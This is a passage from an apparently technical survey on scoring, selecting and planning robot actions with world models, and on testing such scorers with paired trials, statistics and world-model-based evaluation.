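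*EmbodiedSkills* tests this penalty on CLIPort, a simulated benchmark of pick-and-place tasks. The policy proposes five actions, and three world action models predict and score the result of each. After the selected action, the policy continues alone. An episode is a *rescue* if it succeeds only because of the selection and a *harm* if it fails only because of it.

| Selection rule | Successes out of 1,800 | Rescues | Harms |
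|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own first choice | 611 | – | – |
| Average of three models | 643 | 103 | 71 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 661 | 87 | 37 |

The penalty prevented 34 harms but also 16 rescues. Averaging alone did no better than the best single model, which reached 647 successes. But the gain from the penalty was only one percentage point, and other settings mattered more. For example, halving or doubling the width of the prediction network lowered success by about two points.

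### When the whole ensemble is wrong

An ensemble measures only the part of the error on which its members differ. The score from model *m* can be written as

$$s^m(a) = t(a) + c(a) + e^m(a)$$

where $t$ is the true progress, $c$ is an error that all the models share, and $e^m$ is the model's own error. The standard deviation reflects the spread of $e^m$. It doesn't change with $c$, and adding more models doesn't reduce $c$ either.

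Models trained on the same data can make the same errors, which a penalty on their disagreement can miss. If no recording shows a cup pinched by its rim, three networks may all predict a gain of about 14 points, as if the pinch were a firm grip. The standard deviation of their predictions is then close to zero, and so is the penalty. The three models in *EmbodiedSkills* learn from the same data and use the same image encoder, and the paper lists correlated errors as one cause of harmful choices. The mislabelled positions on Wall are an extreme case, since every model trained on them learns the same wrong step size. Penalising disagreement there still raised CEM's success, but by less than the round-trip check.

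Using different encoders might make the models' errors less alike. On CLIPort, three systems that combined two encoders succeeded in 36.2% to 36.6% of episodes, compared with 36.7% for three models sharing one encoder. The systems differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence against mixing encoders.

Real outcomes can expose a shared error. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* uses them while training a language-model agent on text-based household and science tasks. For each training task, the agent completes one main episode and three branches, each of which tries a different action at a randomly chosen step. The system records how often the action with the higher predicted value actually did better, grouped by the size of the gap between the two values. It gives later comparisons with a similar gap more or less weight in training accordingly. In a preliminary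 test, the critic correctly ranked 11 of 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none.

This calibration measures how reliable a gap of a given size is on average across many situations. An overrated untried action may also have a large gap, and it would get the same weight as a familiar action whose equally large gap is justified.

### Keeping the policy's action unless another clearly beats it

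On CLIPort, *EmbodiedSkills* scores every candidate relative to the policy's own first choice. If model *m* gives candidate *i* the value $v^{m,i}$ and the first choice the value $v^{m,0}$, the score is

$$s^{m,i} = 0.1\tanh\big(v^{m,i} - v^{m,0}\big)$$

The first choice always scores zero, with no disagreement between the models. With $k=1$, another candidate can replace it only if its average lead is larger than the standard deviation of that lead. Suppose the three models give one candidate leads of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The average is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.008, so this candidate beats the first choice. A second candidate has leads of 0.09, 0.08 and −0.05. Its average is also 0.04, but its standard deviation is 0.064, so the system rejects it.

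The same work also tested repeated selection on MetaWorld, where the system chose among five chunks from π0.5 throughout each episode. A small extra network estimated whether each replacement would help or harm. Success rose from 76.3% to 78.6% over 2,500 episodes, as selection turned 213 failures into successes but made 154 successful episodes fail. Success fell on eight of the 50 tasks, including a drop from 48% to 18% on turning a dial. Resampling the tasks to measure how much the result depended on them gave a 95% interval of −1.3 to 6.2 points for the gain. Comparing replacements with the policy's own action therefore didn't prevent frequent harm. The failure-gated selector described earlier is stricter, because it considers alternatives only when it predicts that the policy's chunk will fail.

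### Planning only when the policy is in trouble

In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a planner. The policy acts alone until a monitor detects a loss of progress. The planner then takes over for a few actions and returns control to the policy.

The monitor learns from 200 of the policy's own episodes per task, labelled only as successes or failures. Its training target is

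$$V(s) = (1-\gamma) + \gamma\,\min\{l(s),\,V(s')\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $l(s)$ is −1 in the final state of a successful episode and +1 everywhere else. Working backwards through a successful episode gives $V = 1 - 2\gamma^{k+1}$ for a state $k$ steps before the end, while every state in a failed episode gets 1. This is the discounted outcome label from earlier, turned upside down and rescaled, so low values are good. The system averages five networks over the last three observations and triggers the planner when the result exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts near 1 and falls almost to 0 over the first 120 frames, because successful episodes also have high values at the start.

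Once triggered, the planner queries the policy for one chunk and uses CEM to search around it in a learned world model. Adding independent noise to every command would produce jerky movements that no robot in the data had made. Crosby and colleagues therefore fit the noise to recorded chunks. With ten steps and six motion commands per step, a chunk has 60 numbers, but 13 directions account for 98% of the variation in the data. The planner changes the chunk only along those directions:

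$$\delta = 0.6\,U\Lambda^{1/2}\varepsilon$$

The columns of $U$ are the 13 directions, $\Lambda$ contains their variances, and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The planner does not change the policy's proposed gripper command. On four tasks, this method succeeded 80.9% of the time, versus 76.2% with generic smooth noise.

Fitting the noise to the data keeps the movements similar to recorded ones, but they may not have been recorded in a similar situation. For example, a smooth downward reach may be common in the recordings but untried above a cup lying on its side. CriticJEPA's anchored refinement depends more on the situation because it penalises distance from a proposal made for the current state.

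Crosby and colleagues tested the full system on ten LIBERO tasks with altered starting positions, running each episode with and without the planner. Over 3,000 pairs of runs, the planner raised success from 72.6% to 81.5%, rescuing 369 episodes that the policy would have failed and ruining 102 that it would have completed. The monitor triggered in 94% of the episodes that the policy would have failed and in 16% of those it would have completed. By these figures, when the planner intervened, it rescued nearly half of the failing episodes and ruined about three in ten of the successful ones. If it had intervened in every episode with the same rates, it would have ruined around 640 and rescued only around 390. The real rates might differ, but the estimate suggests that the system depends heavily on its monitor.

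The planner can still exploit errors in the world model. When the robot had to put a wine bottle on top of a cabinet, the model predicted that the robot would grasp the thin bottle when it didn't, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. On that task, using the planner turned nine failed episodes into successes but made twelve fail that would have succeeded without it.

### Agreement among predicted futures

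World action models offer another check, since each candidate comes with a predicted future. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, measured how closely these futures match what really follows. Their consistency score is

$$c = e^{-0.1\,d(o,\hat o)}$$

where $d$ is the mean squared difference between the features of the real observation $o$ and the predicted one $\hat o$. In most tasks, successful episodes had higher consistency than failed ones. In those tasks, consistency separated the two with an AUROC of 0.77 for Cosmos Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA, another world action model. Both figures leave out the tasks in which failures were more consistent, so they overstate how well the score works in general.

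A robot can't compare a prediction with the real outcome before it acts, so Ruan and colleagues use agreement among predictions as a substitute. The model samples eight actions with their predicted futures, the system averages the futures, and the robot executes the action whose future is closest to the average. Averaging is meant to cancel individual prediction errors. But the candidates are different actions, so their true futures differ too, and agreement favours the policy's most common behaviour, whether good or bad. For example, if six of the eight actions pinch the cup's rim, the average future will look like a rim pinch, and one of those six will probably be chosen.

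The measured gains are small. Success rose by 0.7 points on RoboCasa, to 67.3%, and by 2.8 points on RoboTwin, to 93.0%. Each method had about 1,200 trials on RoboCasa and about 500 on RoboTwin, so chance could explain both gains. Agreement among the proposed actions may be nearly as informative as a learned evaluator's scores. In the MetaWorld experiment from *EmbodiedSkills*, KeyStone, which compares only the proposed action chunks and uses no learned evaluator, completed 1,955 of the 2,500 episodes, while EmbodiedSkills completed 1,966.

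### Checking a future from two cameras

Zhao, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Verification*, check each predicted future separately. Their method, GeoBoN, uses the images that a world action model predicts for a fixed camera and for a camera on the robot's wrist. If both images show the same physical scene, their depths should match. A pretrained geometry model estimates the depth at each pixel $p$ of the fixed view, $d(p)$. It also reconstructs the scene in 3D from the wrist view, and projecting that reconstruction into the fixed view gives a second depth, $d^{\text{proj}}(p)$. The error is the average of

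$$\left|\log\frac{d^{\text{proj}}(p)}{d(p)}\right|$$

over the pixels where both are available, and the robot executes the candidate with the smallest error. A cup whose rim has merged with the fingers in one view but not in the other would raise this error.

Zhao, Cho and colleagues compared GeoBoN with their own implementation of the agreement method, using eight candidates per decision:

| Benchmark and model | One sample | Agreement | GeoBoN |
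|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, Cosmos Policy | 66.3% | 67.1% | 68.4% |
| RoboCasa, X-WAM | 80.8% | 77.4% | 82.5% |
| LIBERO-Long, LingBot-VA | 97.2% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| RoboTwin, Motus | 87.8% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

Agreement lowered success in two of the four settings, though the original code wasn't public, so the new implementation may differ from it. GeoBoN raised success overall in all four settings but lowered it on tasks where the policy was already strong. On the door and drawer tasks in RoboCasa, X-WAM's success fell from 96.7% to 92.1%.

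GeoBoN is also subject to the optimizer's curse. In some selections, the winning image was almost identical to another candidate's but had a much lower error, which suggests that the difference came from noise in the geometry model. The share of such selections rose from 7% with two candidates to 12% with eight and 32% with sixteen. This may be why, in most settings, success stopped rising or fell slightly between eight and sixteen candidates.

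A quicker check can limit how often GeoBoN is used. It compares the direction the commands should move the arm with the motion visible between the current image and the predicted one. The system samples more candidates only if the two directions clearly conflict. With Cosmos Policy on RoboCasa, it did so in a quarter of decisions. The success rate was 67.9%, compared with 68.4% when using GeoBoN for every decision, and the average decision took 1.3 seconds instead of 3.7.

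### A believable future without progress

These checks test whether a prediction is believable, not whether the action helps. For example, two camera views and several samples can all agree that an action will knock a cup over.

The outcome of doing nothing is especially easy to predict. Ruan and colleagues found that in some tasks, such as turning on a sink tap, consistency was higher in failed episodes than in successful ones, because the robot had stalled and the model correctly predicted a still scene. They call this *background collapse*. Across all episodes, consistency fell as the scene changed more, with correlations of −0.47 for Cosmos Policy and −0.35 for LingBot-VA. Among the four ways to grasp a cup, a consistency score would therefore tend to favour moving slightly closer and waiting, which gains only two points.

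A consistency check therefore needs to be used with a progress score, as in WISE. Whether the two scores are multiplied or added, their relative weight still has to be chosen, and a large weight on consistency can again favour standing still. A planner can instead use consistency only to reject implausible futures, then rank the rest by progress, so that the robot isn't rewarded for being predictable. But the rejection threshold has to allow for the larger prediction errors that come with useful movement.

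### Training on the planner's own failures

Retraining the world model on the results of the planner's actions can correct its errors, which penalties and checks don't do. PETS retrains its model this way after each trial.

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a network called RP1 to improve action plans. It receives a plan, the plan's predicted value and the gradient of that value, and it outputs a better plan. Because RP1 learns entirely through a frozen world model, it can learn to exploit the model's errors. The researchers found this in the failed episodes on Cube, where the gripper missed the cube but LeWM, one of the two world models they tested, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. This happened even though RP1 limited its actions to the range in the demonstrations, and a better search couldn't have fixed the prediction.

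They let RP1 control the simulated robot, recorded the episodes, fine-tuned the world model on them, and then retrained RP1. A robot that does nothing succeeds in 56% of these episodes, so the last column shows how much of the remaining 44 percentage points each version gained.

| World model | Version | Success | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | Original | 92.7% | 83% |
| LeWM | Fine-tuned | 95.0% | 89% |
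| PLDM | Original | 85.3% | 67% |
| PLDM | Fine-tuned | 93.3% | 85% |

Sommer and Schilling report that the imagined grasps became much less common with LeWM but did not disappear. They ran two rounds and kept the one that did better in validation. For LeWM that was the first, so repeating the process doesn't always help. They didn't test fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data, so some of the gain may come from having more data rather than from using the planner's failures.

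### Recording alternatives to the demonstrations

Developers with a simulator can collect examples of bad actions before the planner finds them. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) started from every fourth state in 206 demonstrations of PushT, added noise to the demonstrator's next eight actions, and recorded the results as 6,013 branches. Pandya then trained 15 pairs of small world models. In each pair, one model was trained on the demonstrations alone and the other on an equal mixture of demonstrations and branches.

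| Measure | Demonstrations only | With branches |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on demonstrated actions | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Prediction error on random actions | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Rank correlation with true cost | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Target covered by the block when planning | 43.8% | 78.4% |

The branches greatly improved the planner's results, but a test on demonstrated actions would have shown no benefit from them. Without the branches, planning did much worse than the same model's policy acting alone, which covered 72.1% of the target.

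Even with the branches, the planner overestimated its progress. It predicted that its selected plans would reduce the cost by 10.9 pixels on average, but the true reduction was 1.2. The branches were altered demonstrations, whereas the planner selected the plans that the model rated best, and those were likely to reflect the model's remaining errors. Scoring the learned policy's proposals with exact scores from the simulator instead of learned ones raised coverage by another 12.2 points. A separate policy that only imitated the demonstrations covered 78.3%, about as much as the planner, although the planner completed the task more often (32.8% compared with 23.3%).

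### When the policy changes

New data can also go out of date as a policy improves, because the policy reaches new states and proposes new actions. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* therefore retrains its world model, critic and reliability estimates throughout training. In its preliminary tests, the world model exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. When a policy explores new places, the model will have to predict new objects more often.

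Crosby and colleagues tested whether a safeguard still helps after the policy is updated. They fine-tuned π0.5 on its own successful episodes and left the monitor and world model unchanged. On a task that requires opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside, the planner had raised the original policy's success from 57.0% to 67.0%, but it lowered the fine-tuned policy's success from 75.3% to 66.0%. The monitor detected failures about as well as before, and the researchers attribute the drop to the world model's weakness on this task. Both policies had nearly the same success rate with the planner, which suggests that the planner had become the limiting factor. On another task, opening a middle drawer, the planner still raised the fine-tuned policy's success from 81.0% to 95.3%. Developers therefore need to compare results with and without a safeguard on each task whenever they update the policy.

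### When every candidate is poor

If all the candidates would knock the cup over, the system has to *abstain*, which means executing none of them. To do this, it needs to know whether the best candidate is good enough. A threshold on the highest score is unreliable because of the optimizer's curse. Suppose all 16 candidates are untried actions like those in the example above, each with a true progress of −0.05 and a scoring error of 0.15. At least one will score above 0.05 in 99% of decisions. After a penalty of two standard deviations, this happens in only 6%, again provided that the system estimates the uncertainty correctly. The threshold also has to be set for the number of candidates, since a larger set is more likely to contain an overrated one. Soft selection and reweighting don't help here, because they only change which candidate the system executes.

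What the system should do next depends on why it abstained. Executing the policy's default chunk makes sense if the scorer is only uncertain about the alternatives, but less sense if the default is among the rejected candidates. Sampling again from the same policy will often produce the same poor grasp, so the system may need another source of actions, such as the displaced chunks or new camera views described earlier. It should also limit the number of attempts, because a robot that stays still keeps seeing the same scene and may keep rejecting the same actions.

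The last option is to stop and call a person. Stopping does little harm if a web agent hasn't yet placed an order, but stopping a robot partway through a movement can be unsafe. An arm that freezes while pouring water, for example, will keep pouring. The robot first needs to make a safe final movement, such as setting the jug upright, and this movement shouldn't depend on the scores that the system has just rejected.

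Calling a person at every alarm would also interrupt attempts that the robot could have completed without one, and Crosby and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate how many. In 50 attempts at opening a lunchbox, their real robot succeeded in all 16 where the monitor raised no alarm and in 14 of the 34 where it triggered the planner. If the robot had stopped at the first alarm instead, it would have avoided all 20 failures but completed only 16 attempts without a person's help, rather than 30. In the LIBERO tests, the monitor triggered in roughly 1,120 of the 3,000 episodes, and the policy would have completed about 350 of those by itself, so nearly a third of the calls would have been unnecessary.

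## Testing a scorer before it controls anything

Developers can find most of a scorer's faults before it controls a robot. The tests below run from cheap to expensive, so a scorer that fails early doesn't use up robot time:

1. Execute candidates from the same state and check whether the scorer ranks them correctly.
2. Plot the predicted and true outcomes of the selected action as the number of candidates or the length of the search grows.
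3. Work out both results separately for familiar and untried actions.
4. Run whole episodes with and without the scorer, replanning equally often in both.

### Ranking candidates that the robot has executed

The ranking test runs each candidate several times from the same state. Developers compare the average outcome of the scorer's choice with that of a random choice and that of a held-out oracle, which picks a candidate using some of the runs and is scored on a different run. If the oracle does no better than random choice, the candidates may be practically equal, and the developers need different candidates before a better scorer. If the oracle beats random choice but the scorer doesn't, the scorer isn't separating good candidates from bad ones. A scorer that achieves a clear share of the oracle's gain over random choice is worth testing further.

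Developers should also count how often the scorer changes the action, because tied scores can hide the fact that it has no effect. *dWorldEval* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model that reports progress only in steps of 0.2. On pick-and-place tasks, 0.4 means that the robot has lifted the object, so a firm grip and a slipping one both get 0.4. In a tie, an argmax typically returns the first candidate. If that is the policy's default chunk, the robot acts as it would without the scorer. The success rate then matches that of the unassisted policy, and the scorer looks safe although it never changed an action. Ties are common with some scorers, including two that Yuan and colleagues tested.

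### Comparing more candidates

Developers don't need new trials for every N. Suppose they have executed M candidates from one state and sorted them by score, lowest first. The average true outcome of best-of-N, over all possible subsets of N candidates, is

$$\bar y(N)=\sum_{k=N}^{M}\frac{\binom{k-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\;y_{(k)}$$

where $y_{(k)}$ is the true outcome of the candidate in position *k*. The fraction is the share of subsets in which that candidate has the highest score. Putting the scores in place of the outcomes gives the predicted curve. For the four ways to grasp a cup, the two curves are:

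| Candidates compared | Predicted progress of the choice | True progress of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 13.3 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 14.0 | −6.0 |

A real test would average these curves over many states. If the predicted and true curves rise together, a larger N is worth the extra computation. If the true curve flattens while the predicted one keeps rising, more candidates add only overestimation. If the true curve falls, as it did in some cases Khattar and colleagues ran with a faulty simulator, the developers should limit N and find out which actions the scorer overrates.

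This shortcut doesn't work for a planner, because a longer search produces new plans. Developers have to save the plan after, say, 5, 10 and 20 iterations and execute each one from the same start. They can also calculate the planner's adversarial rate from these runs.

### Familiar and untried actions

An average over all candidates mostly reflects the familiar ones. To separate familiar from unfamiliar candidates, developers can measure how far each chunk is from recorded chunks in similar states, or simply separate the policy's own samples from displaced or optimised ones. For each group, they need to measure the scorer's average overestimation, how well it ranks candidates within each state, and the group's share of both the candidates and the selections. In the earlier example with 16 candidates, untried actions made up 12.5% of the candidates but 39% of the selections.

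A scorer can select untried actions often without harm if they do better than the policy's default, which is possible because some are recoveries. If they do worse, the system should penalise or exclude them. A test with only a handful of untried actions can't establish that the scorer is safe on them, so the developers should execute more.

### Whole episodes against the unassisted policy

A scorer can pass all of these tests and still not help, because the choice between candidates may rarely matter or the scene may change during scoring. Closed-loop trials measure the combined effect if the comparison is fair. For example, if the robot with the scorer replans every eight actions and the robot without it every sixteen, fresher observations could explain the gain. A third group that picks at random from the same candidates, with the same delay, separates the scorer's effect from the effects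 of sampling and waiting.

The people running the trials can also bias them, for example by placing the cup more carefully for the system they expect to win. The humanoid robot maker 1X guards against this with double-blind comparisons, described in *1X World Model* (2025). A randomly chosen model controls each run, on one robot in one setting, and the company combines the results afterwards.

### How many trials are enough

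With 50 trials per system and success near 65%, the 95% interval on the difference between two systems extends on each side by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.65\times 0.35}{50}} \approx 0.19$$

or 19 percentage points. An observed gain of ten points is therefore compatible with a loss of nine or a gain of 29. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

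$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

trials. For a rise from 75% to 80%, that is roughly 1,090 per system, or 2,180 in total. A rise from 65% to 80% needs only about 135 per system.

Pairing can reduce the number. Developers run both systems from each initial state and count the pairs in which only one of them succeeds. If *b* is the share of pairs in which only the assisted robot succeeds and *c* the share in which only the unassisted one does, the number of pairs needed is about

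$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

In the LIBERO tests by Crosby and colleagues and the MetaWorld tests in *EmbodiedSkills*, the two systems had different outcomes in around 15% of pairs. At that rate, about 460 pairs are enough to detect a five-point gain (*b* = 0.10, *c* = 0.05), which is less than half as many runs as before. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs if the initial state doesn't affect the outcome. At success rates of 75% and 80%, 35% of pairs would then differ by chance, and the formula gives 1,090 pairs again.

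Many trials on a few tasks don't establish that a scorer will help on other tasks. For the MetaWorld gain, treating the pairs as independent gives an interval of about 0.9 to 3.9 points, which is evidence that selection helped on those tasks. Resampling the tasks, which tests whether selection would help on similar new ones, gives an interval that includes zero.

### What success leaves out

A robot can complete more tasks and also break more cups, so developers should report safety violations, damage and time separately from success. Measuring rare harms takes many trials. If 50 trials produce no violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is still nearly 6%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 trials without a violation. Time limits should count seconds as well as robot steps, because counting only steps leaves out the time spent simulating.

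Combining everything into one score can hide the differences. 1X lets a robot grasp objects for ten minutes at a time and computes

$$\frac{\text{successes} - 3\times\text{resets} + 0.3\times\text{attempts}}{\text{attempts}}$$

A robot with 20 successes in 40 attempts and no resets scores 0.8, the same as a robot with 32 successes in 40 attempts that needed four resets, though a home user would notice the difference. 1X intends the last term to reward frequent attempts, but after the division the term adds 0.3 to every robot's score, regardless of the number of attempts.

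### Using a world model as the test

Since real trials are slow, several groups run them in a world model instead. The policy chooses actions from a predicted image, the world model predicts the next images from those actions, and the two steps repeat until the episode ends. A judge decides from the predicted episode whether the task succeeded, and the share of successes is the policy's estimated success rate.

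Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, tested an early version of this method against the LIBERO simulator, with GPT-4o as the judge. The world model's training data included episodes from OpenVLA, the policy they evaluated. They added random noise to OpenVLA's actions to produce policies that behaved differently from the training data. They report that the world model underrated OpenVLA and overrated the noisy policies, but ranked the noisy policies in the correct order.

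Their two sets of results look less favourable when combined. Averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks, the unaltered policy's actual success rate was 67%, and the world model estimated 42%. With the smallest amount of noise, the actual rate fell to 9%, but the estimate was 50%. The two estimates are within their margins of error, so the world model failed to detect a real drop of 58 points. The same error could make a scorer look better than it is if it moves a policy towards untried actions.

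*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares a later version with real robots and reports a high correlation and the correct ranking of policies. A third-party summary puts the correlation at 0.78 for three policies on 17 tasks. OpenVLA succeeded 70.6% of the time in reality and 67.4% in the world model, far ahead of Octo and RT-1-X in both. Octo beat RT-1-X by only 1.5 points in 170 real trials each, which could easily be chance, so the correct ranking shows only that the world model can distinguish OpenVLA from two much weaker policies.

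The 1X model predicts four-second clips and a value learned from successes and failures. On a task of moving objects between shelves, it predicted the outcome correctly 63% of the time, and 71% after also training on data from a second task. Guessing would give 50%. Without failed episodes in its training data, the model tended to predict success, for example by predicting that objects would move to where the robot could grasp them. Adding failures of the robot's own policies helped, but adding failures that people staged by remote control didn't.

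1X says that a world model with 70% accuracy can identify the better of two policies nine times out of ten if their true success rates differ by 15 points. Whether it can depends on the number of simulated episodes. If the model errs equally often on successes and failures, the 15-point gap shrinks to six points in simulation. For success rates near 50%, identifying the better policy nine times out of ten then takes about 230 simulated episodes per policy, compared with 37 real ones. If the model's errors favour one policy, running more episodes will not correct the result.

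Li and colleagues report the highest correlations of the three groups, at 0.91 on LIBERO, 0.93 on RoboTwin and 0.92 on a real two-armed robot. To check whether their model's predictions depend on the actions, they gave it actions from other episodes. The error in the predicted changes about doubled, from 0.32 to 0.70, and the correlation with true success fell as they swapped more actions. A model whose predictions don't depend on the actions would pass a test of image quality but show no such change. In one of their examples, WorldGym received the actions of a missed grasp and generated a successful pickup.

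### What a high correlation can hide

All of these figures come from the world models' own developers, and competing teams tend to report lower ones. Two such teams tested Ctrl-World, another robot world model. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.33 for Ctrl-World and 0.95 for its own model, while *Token-World* (2026) reports 0.58 and 0.79. A team may put less work into a competitor's model, but the correlation also depends on the policies and tasks in the test, which helps explain why the two figures for Ctrl-World differ.

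A correlation doesn't reveal a constant bias. Before *ProWorld* added failures to its training data, the line fitted to its results implied an estimated success rate of 18% for a policy that never succeeds. Adding them reduced this to 11%, while the correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) likewise found that tasks were easier in both of its world models than in reality.

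The correlation also depends on how much the policies' success rates differ. If five policies have true success rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the world model's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, the expected correlation is about 0.96. But if a scorer improves a policy by five points and the errors for the two versions are independent, the same world model ranks them correctly only two times in three. Errors shared by both versions would cancel and make the comparison more accurate, unless they favour the actions the scorer selects.

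The policy must also choose its actions in response to the predicted images. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 for six policies, but its world model received actions that each policy had already produced. This setup tests the predictions but doesn't test how a policy would react to a wrong one.

### When the selector and the test share errors

Using the same world model to choose actions and to judge them is circular, because the chosen action is already the one whose predicted outcome the model rated highest. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that exploits the simulator's errors.

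A different model trained on the same data reduces the problem only as far as its errors differ. In the earlier normal model, let the judge's errors be as large as the scorer's, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the two. The gain that the judge measures for best-of-N is, on average,

$$\frac{m_N\,(\sigma_t^2+\rho\,\sigma_e^2)}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

In the numerical example for that model, the scorer predicted a gain of about 11 points when the true gain was about one. A judge whose errors correlate at 0.5 with the scorer's would still measure a gain of 6.1 points, and a judge would measure the true gain only if its errors were unrelated to the scorer's. Changing the judge that watches the videos doesn't help if the world model still generates a successful grasp where the real grasp would fail.

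Developers can look for shared errors by running the assisted and unassisted policies both in the world model and on the robot. If the world model overestimates the assisted policy more than the unassisted one, it can't measure the scorer's benefit. *World-Gymnast* (2026) is set up for this kind of check because it trains policies inside WorldGym and also tests them on real robots. A world model can still help developers reject weak versions and find difficult starting scenes, but the final comparison needs trials that its errors can't influence.

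### Symptoms and next checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Success is identical with and without the scorer | Tied scores, or a margin that no candidate exceeds | Count ties and changed actions |
| The held-out oracle does no better than random | Candidates with the same effect, or too few runs to tell them apart | Add runs, then try displaced actions |
| The scorer separates states well but doesn't beat a random choice | It judges the situation and ignores the action | Measure ranking within each state |
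| Predicted outcomes rise with N while true ones fall | Overrated untried actions | Split the selected actions by familiarity |
| Every candidate gets nearly the same predicted future | The world model ignores actions, or the candidates are alike | Swap in actions from other episodes |
| The gain disappears when both systems replan equally often | Fresher observations caused it | Compare with a random choice at that rate |
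| The gain appears in the world model but not on the robot | The selector and the test share errors | Compare the overestimation with and without the scorer |
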